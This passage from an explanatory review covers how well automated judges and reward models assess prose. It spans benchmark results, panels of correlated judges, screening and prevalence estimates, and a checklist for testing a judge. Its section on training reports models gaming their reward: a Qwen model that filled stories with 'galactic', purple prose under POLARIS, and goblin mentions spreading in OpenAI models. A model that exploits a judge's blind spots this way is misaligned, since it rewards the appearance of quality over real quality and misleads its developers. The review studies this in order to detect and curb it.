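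- The model sees both versions and has to choose the edited one. Each pair appears twice, once in each order, so that the model can't succeed by always choosing the first.
- The model sees one version and has to predict its score.

The best results came from training a fairly small model, ModernBERT-Large, on both kinds. It processes text but doesn't generate any, and it beat versions built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

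Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the models on 4,729 human preferences from five collections. Guessing would score 50%.

| Collection | What the judges compared | Reward model | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI writing | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Longer stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
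| Style Mimic | Two passages by people | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena | Two AI answers, rated by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

GPT-4o nearly always preferred AI writing to human writing in Synthetic Mirror. Five worked examples raised its average to 54.3%, and more examples did not help.

The reward model's ten-point lead over o3 comes entirely from the first two collections, Synthetic Mirror and LAMP. On the other three, o3 averaged about 71% and the reward model 66%. A program that detects AI text got every Synthetic Mirror pair right, so the reward model could have succeeded there by recognizing AI writing. The LAMP pairs come from the same source as the reward model's training data.

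Given a draft and a revision from LAMP, the reward model usually picked the version that experts preferred, while o3 picked it less often than random guessing would. A writer choosing between two versions of a paragraph might still get better advice from the small trained model, at least if the paragraph resembles the ones in LAMP.

#### Stories from Reddit

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) had far more data in *LitBench*, but less direct labels. They collected stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, and treated the story with more upvotes in each pair as the better one. A story can get more votes by being online for longer, so they used only pairs in which the more popular story was newer. They also balanced lengths, because popular stories tended to be longer.

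Models trained on 43,827 of these pairs agreed with readers on 78% of the test pairs. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73%. Both results are old, and a current untrained model may well have closed the five-point gap. Training a model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its agreement to 72%.

Selecting pairs carefully mattered more than using more data. The performance of a small model trained on about a million unfiltered pairs levelled off well below that of one trained on the selected pairs.

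However, agreement with Reddit readers is weak evidence that a model can find flaws. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke. Some losing stories were confusing, but grammatical errors and incoherence were not typical. A model could therefore do well by recognizing what readers enjoy.

The benefit also shrank on new material. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used a trained model to pick the best and worst. Crowdworkers preferred the story it ranked best only 56.4% of the time. These stories probably differed less in quality than the Reddit ones, but picking the best and worst of 64 should give a good judge an advantage.

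### Why a score doesn't locate a fault

A reward model gives a passage a single score, and many different problems can produce the same score. For example, a 6 might mean one terrible sentence or ten slightly dull ones.

In the close-reading data, the reward model's score for a passage is a weak guide to its individual phrases. Higher scores predicted that writers were more likely to find an expression creative and to think it fitted its context, with odds ratios of 1.30 and 1.33 per point in the study's latest version. By this estimate, if writers reject 4 of the 50 expressions in one passage, they would reject about 3 of 50 in a passage that scores one point higher. The score doesn't identify which expressions they would reject, and it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in their answers. Some of that 2% may come from recognizing which model wrote the passage.

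Changing one phrase at a time and scoring the passage again might reveal the fault. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried something similar by applying the experts' edits one by one. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, so on average the model does respond to small improvements.

But 0.2 is too small a difference to rely on in a single case. When two versions of a text differed by 0.5 points or less, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the difference was more than 3 points. A writer who tested 50 phrases this way would find many apparent improvements that an expert would not notice or would reject. A replacement could also score higher because it is unusually good, even though nothing was wrong with the original.

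Reward models are better suited to choosing among finished revisions. Chakrabarty and colleagues produced 20 revisions of each of 100 AI-written drafts and had nine professional writers rank some of them. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for a random revision that scored at least as well as the draft, and 2.26 for the draft itself. Choosing revisions by score can therefore improve a text without anyone identifying what was wrong with it.

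### Panels of judges

If judges make different mistakes, a group of them should do better than one. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues reported that a panel of smaller models from different companies outperformed a single large judge and cost less than a seventh as much.

The advantage of panels of cheap models may not extend to finding bad writing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, had panels look for low-quality texts among language model output, where such texts are increasingly rare. The task was hard for both models and crowdworkers, though the models did better overall. Panels of frontier models did better than a single model, but panels of cheaper models agreed less well with careful judgements by developers. Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on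 short factual questions. The panels in Li and colleagues' study judged whole texts, so the results don't show whether a panel can find the faulty sentence.

#### Judges that make the same mistakes

Voting helps less when the judges tend to be wrong about the same items. Suppose the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means the judges always fail together. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that n judges are worth is

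n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.44, nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got the same number by testing nine frontier models from seven families. The models decided whether one statement follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with those of 100 people per item. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than nine independent judges would have achieved, and the best single judge always did at least as well as the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they could use the correct answers.

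Asking the same model several times is even worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang measured error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 in such panels on a set of difficult comparisons. If a judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right about 84% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.7, that falls to about 71% by Yang and colleagues' method.

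Their own example is less clear because the judge, a small Qwen model, was wrong more often than right, so adding independent votes would have lowered its accuracy. Going from one vote to five instead raised it from 46.3% to 48.2%. Their predictions across all the single-model panels are better evidence. Assuming independent votes typically put the predictions off by 8 or 9 points, while allowing for correlation reduced the error to less than 1 point. Mixing models from different families also helped less than independent votes would have.

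*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 cases in which a cheaper judging model, Jev Choice, confidently gave an answer that differed from the human label. Three LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev Choice in 96% to 97% of their 252 verdicts. Some of the labels may have been wrong, because the judges generally agreed with each other more than with the labels. Either way, a second model's agreement adds little to the first model's verdict.

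None of these three studies had judges mark flaws in prose, but the close-reading results give some reason to expect the same difficulty. Models from competing companies had similar close-reading scores, though they may have missed different phrases. Comparing their lists of quotations would show whether they did. If so, combining the lists could raise recall.

The combined list would also contain more false alarms. Requiring a majority would remove many of them, but it would also remove the correct flags that only one judge made. To show that a panel detects flaws better, researchers would have to compare it with the best single judge when both raise the same number of flags. No voting rule can recover a flaw that every judge misses, and this also limited the veto in the study of programming feedback.

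#### Judges that check or argue with each other

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* found that having a second judge review the first one's verdict was largely ineffective. Yang and colleagues instead let two judges argue for up to three rounds, and saw large changes when a weak judge argued with a strong one. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached 89.7% when paired with GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so including the weaker judge may have added cost without improving the score.

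### Newer models

Replacing a judge with a newer one doesn't reliably help either. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four datasets of human judgements. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points from one release to the next in the tests that compared pairs of answers, and none of the changes was clearly distinguishable from chance. These tests measure general judging ability. The releases were also close together, so a larger jump between generations could have a bigger effect.

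Most of the available comparisons on prose are between models of a similar age. Saakyan and colleagues, for example, found little difference between GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence on grammar is more encouraging. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 on the easier sentences in the M-GATE test, although its high reasoning effort may explain part of the gain. It still had trouble with the hardest sentences.

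## What can an automated critic of writing be trusted to do?

An automated critic's mistakes matter more in some uses than in others. An author can ignore a bad suggestion, but an editor who reads only the drafts the critic flags never sees the faults in the others, and a model trained with the critic will repeat whatever the critic rewards.

### Suggestions to an author

Flagging possible faults in a draft is the most forgiving use of an automated critic, because a person decides what to do about each flag. A missed fault leaves the draft no worse, so precision matters more than recall. If considering a flag takes 30 seconds and finding a real fault saves five minutes of proofreading, the flags are worth reading when more than one in ten is right.

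That calculation leaves out the harm done when an author accepts a false flag. GPT-5.2 flagged many of the phrases that professional translators admired most, and a writer who followed its flags would end up with flatter prose. A judge that only explains why it flagged a sentence is safer than one that rewrites the sentence unasked.

*PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking unfinished scientific papers, including their prose, figures, references and code. In the writing check, a language model reads the paper section by section and must quote the sentence at issue word for word. It labels clear mistakes, such as "trian" for "train", as errors. If a sentence is understandable but could be clearer, the model makes a suggestion and leaves the decision to the author. If the quoted sentence isn't in the draft, the author can dismiss the objection. Models sometimes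 correct typos as they copy, so a program that checks each quotation against the text would also help.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 30 drafts by 25 graduate students. The students judged all 1,299 findings from six of its checks, about 43 per draft, and accepted 70.6% as real issues. The share accepted ranged from 23.5% to 97.0% between papers. The students rejected 27% of the findings about writing, figures and citations, compared with 11% of those about theory, related work and experiments. The 27% combines writing with figures and citations. Figures had the lowest acceptance rate of any check, at 42%, so the rate for writing was higher than that. Writing and language drew nine favourable comments, more than any other aspect except the breadth of the review.

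The system's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Across all six checks, students rejected 25% of the findings it labelled as errors but only 18% of its more tentative warnings. They may have rejected more of the errors because a definite claim is easier to refute.

Authors rated the feedback as helpful overall for all 30 drafts, and the rating was the same for the drafts where they accepted the largest and smallest shares of suggestions. Authors can evidently tolerate many wrong flags. But they judged only what the system raised, so the test doesn't measure how many faults it missed. A novelist might also reject far more of the suggestions, since awkward phrasing is seldom deliberate in a scientific paper but may be in a novel.

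### Screening drafts

An editor might want to read only the drafts that a judge flags. Missed faults matter most here, because nobody will look for them.

For example, suppose that 20% of passages contain a fault, and that the judge flags 25% of the faulty passages and 4% of the sound ones. These flagging rates were typical of the judges of programming feedback and serve here only as an illustration.

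| | Share that contain a fault |
|---|---|
| All passages | 20% |
| Passages the judge flags | 61% |
| Passages the judge does not flag | 16% |

A flag is strong evidence of a fault, but the lack of one hardly lowers the odds that a passage is faulty. A judge that flagged 90% of the faulty passages and 20% of the sound ones would be much better for screening, because only 3% of the passages it left unflagged would be faulty. But the editor would have to read 34% of all passages instead of 8%.

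*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check AI agents handling transactions, includes a case in which the judge flagged nothing. The paper notes that a flag rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true defect rate unless people check some of the cases independently.

An editor can estimate how often an automated critic misses bad writing by reading a random sample of the drafts it didn't flag. If a careful reader finds no serious fault in 60 of them, the share of unflagged drafts with such a fault is probably below 5%. (When a sample contains no cases, 3 divided by the sample size gives roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.) A critic can also decide the order in which people read drafts, which is much less risky if they eventually read them all.

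### Measuring how often a model writes badly

A developer may want to know what share of a model's passages contain a fault without needing to know which ones. A judge can miss most of the faults and still be useful for this, provided that its error rates are known and stable. Rewritten in terms of flags, the correction that Jain and colleagues used for lenient judges is:

true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

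*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. With a detection rate of 25% and a false-flag rate of 4%, a flag rate of 8.2% implies a true rate of (8.2 − 4) ÷ (25 − 4), or 20%, which is more than twice the uncorrected figure.

The two error rates have to come from texts that people have labelled, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls a calibration dataset. A small dataset leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the 25% detection rate came from only 50 faulty passages, the real rate could easily be anywhere from 13% to 37%, and the same 8.2% flag rate could mean that anywhere from 47% down to 13% of passages are faulty. Labelling is also slow. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling the programming feedback from five models took 200 person-hours.

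#### When detection is close to the false-flag rate

In the example, the detection rate is 21 percentage points above the false-flag rate, so an error of one point in the flag rate changes the answer by nearly five points. If the judge caught only 6% of the faults, the difference would be two points, and the same error would change the answer by 50 points. If the two rates were equal, the flag rate would contain no information about the true rate, because the judge would flag faulty and sound passages equally often, and the formula would divide by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns about small differences between the two rates.

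#### When the error rates change

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates on the new texts differ from those on the labelled ones. In each row of the next table, the true rate is 20%, but the developer still uses the old error rates of 25% and 4%.

| What is different about the new texts | Flag rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 20% |
| The faults are subtler, so detection falls to 10% | 5.2% | 6% |
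| The prose is more unusual, so false flags rise to 8% | 11.4% | 35% |

The case in the second row is especially dangerous when comparing a new model with an old one. If the new model makes just as many mistakes but they are harder to spot, its writing will seem much better.

Even careful studies may have to assume that error rates carry over to cases they haven't tested. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. Its judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The detection rate was about 84 percentage points above the false-flag rate, which makes the correction quite stable. But none of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers. The paper assumes that the judge is equally accurate on such pairs and acknowledges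 that this is untested.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the labelled sample the same way as the texts to be measured. So an automated critic's error rates on news articles should not be used to correct its measurements of fiction.

The rates must also refer to the same unit. Suppose a passage has five faulty phrases and the judge has a 25% chance of catching each one independently. It will catch at least one phrase in 76% of such passages. A developer who put 25% into the formula when counting faulty passages would get the wrong answer.

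#### Counting difficult constructions

Another option is to use a measure that doesn't depend on a judge's flags. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) counts constructions known to be harder for readers to process. It reports that, compared with paraphrases of the same text, frontier models overuse several of these constructions, including rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and clauses that leave out "that", as in "the book she read". These counts can show that a model's prose has become harder to read, but not whether a simply worded phrase fits its context.

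### Training a writing model

When a judge is used in training, the model writes several versions of a text, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of writing more likely. This is the most demanding of the four uses, because training also reinforces writing that the judge scores highly by mistake. A judge that is accurate on ordinary writing may not be accurate on the writing of a model trained to raise its scores.

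#### Why misfits could increase

Suppose a model can write either a plain phrase or a daring one. Readers give a plain phrase 0 points, a daring phrase that works 1 point, and a daring phrase that fails −2. If half of the model's daring phrases work, they average −0.5 points, so the model should write plainly.

If the judge recognizes only a quarter of the misfits and takes the rest for successful daring phrases, a misfit earns an average of 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 1, or +0.25 points. Daring phrases as a whole earn about +0.63, so training will encourage them. In this example, even a model whose daring phrases never worked would score higher with them than with plain writing, unless the judge caught at least a third of the misfits.

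Even if the judge neither rewarded nor penalized the misfits it missed, daring phrases would still earn an average of +0.25.

This is an argument about incentives, and the numbers are invented. Heilig's finding that OpenAI's models rated literary nonsense highly makes the assumption about misfits more plausible, but that experiment didn't involve training.

#### What happened when researchers trained models this way

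*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write stories, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge scored six strengths and ten types of fault, and had to quote a short passage for each deduction. The researchers added one of the faults, overwrought language, because models trained to improve the strengths had begun to write purple prose. This is close to what the argument predicts, although purple prose can make perfect sense.

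The overwrought-language criterion covers forced metaphors, sentences that are grammatical but meaningless, such as "she walked to the door because the morning was Tuesday", and text so full of comparisons that it becomes tiring, even if each comparison works. The judge could deduct up to 20 points for these problems.

Training improved the stories in many ways but hardly changed this fault. GPT-5.4 scored the results on a separate set of criteria, where 0 means that a fault is absent and 20 is the worst score:

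| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurish writing | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| Weak dialogue | 11.8 | 5.5 |
| Purple prose | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| Forced poetry or metaphor | 17.4 | 16.3 |

The criterion may have stopped the prose from getting worse, but showing this would require a comparison with a model trained without it. The judge's instructions may also have limited the criterion's effect, because they required the more generous interpretation when it was unclear whether a choice was intentional, unless the text clearly failed.

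Two human readers preferred the trained model to the original in 67.5% of comparisons, with ties counted as half, but they found its language overloaded and noticed contradictory details and confusing transitions. An automatic judge gave one of its ghost stories full marks for coherence. One reader called it "Just bizarre" and gave it 1 out of 5, while the other gave it 4 but thought the explanation was muddled.

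Penalizing forced metaphors more heavily can rank worse stories above better ones. The usual formula combines the scores in the table with eight others, and gives forced metaphor five times the weight of any other score. It gave a badly trained version of the model 41.9 and the original 32.2. The badly trained version's stories had little plot or coherence, but they also had few metaphors. With equal weights, that version scored 26.0 and the original 42.6.

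Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a larger Qwen model to score highly on the *LitBench* reward model, which was itself trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories. The reward kept rising, but the Qwen model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

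Their remedy, Dynalize, has another language model read a sample of the outputs every five training steps and look for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. A judge then deducts points for each habit it finds in later outputs. In the story experiment, the habits included pseudo-profound dialogue with no coherent meaning, which is much closer to a misfit than "galactic" is. With these penalties, the final benchmark score was 60.5. A language model also judges the benchmark, so human readers need to confirm the gain.

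Correcting the reward model in advance was less successful. In a second experiment, on replies to counselling patients, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the habits they had found. The next model they trained against it developed mostly different habits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell.

#### Accounts from AI companies

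OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a small stylistic preference spread through its models. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Responses with this personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions also became more common in answers written without the personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

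This is evidence that training can spread a habit of style, but only indirect evidence about misfits, because a goblin metaphor can fit its context. It also suggests that checking outputs one at a time is not enough. A single goblin or "galactic" looks harmless, and people can see the problem only when they read many outputs together.

Meta has tried to correct automated judges before using them in training. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Meta's researchers removed sections from published computer-science papers and had a model write replacements. Language-model judges preferred the replacements to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The researchers then developed graders that favoured the expert versions and used them to train a writing model, which reportedly improved substantially. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed that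 they had solved the problem of AI slop. The human evidence is far too limited to support such a broad claim, since it consists of 38 judgements, 18 of them by the researchers about sections of their own papers.

### Testing a judge before relying on it

Anyone who plans to use a judge can test it on a modest collection of texts:

1. **Use the intended kind of text.** The passages should come from the same kinds of writers or models that the judge will assess, and some should be passages that an editor would leave alone. Keep a few aside for adjusting the prompt, and don't use them in the test.
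2. **Recruit several expert readers.** At least three should read each passage independently. If the same people read every passage, differences in strictness between readers are easier to measure.
3. **Have them label the full text.** Readers should be free to mark a fault anywhere and should give a reason for each mark. Shaib and colleagues had experts mark spans in 150 news articles and 100 short answers, so this is practical on a moderate scale. About 100 faults are enough to estimate recall to within roughly ten percentage points, though more are necessary if most of them come from a few passages.
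4. **Compare the judge with random choice.** The random spans should match the judge's flags in number and length, and the same matching rule should apply to both.
5. **Score one reader against the others.** Calderon and colleagues' method of leaving out each reader in turn shows whether the judge matches the other readers about as well as a person does. It works only if the readers agree with each other reasonably well.
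6. **Report precision and recall separately.** Include the number of flags per passage and the number on passages where no reader found a fault. Readers who don't know which flags came from the judge should also look at the unmatched ones, because some may be faults that everyone else missed.

People should test the judge again whenever they change the model, the prompt or the kind of text. If the judge is helping to train a writer, they should repeat the test during training on that writer's latest output.
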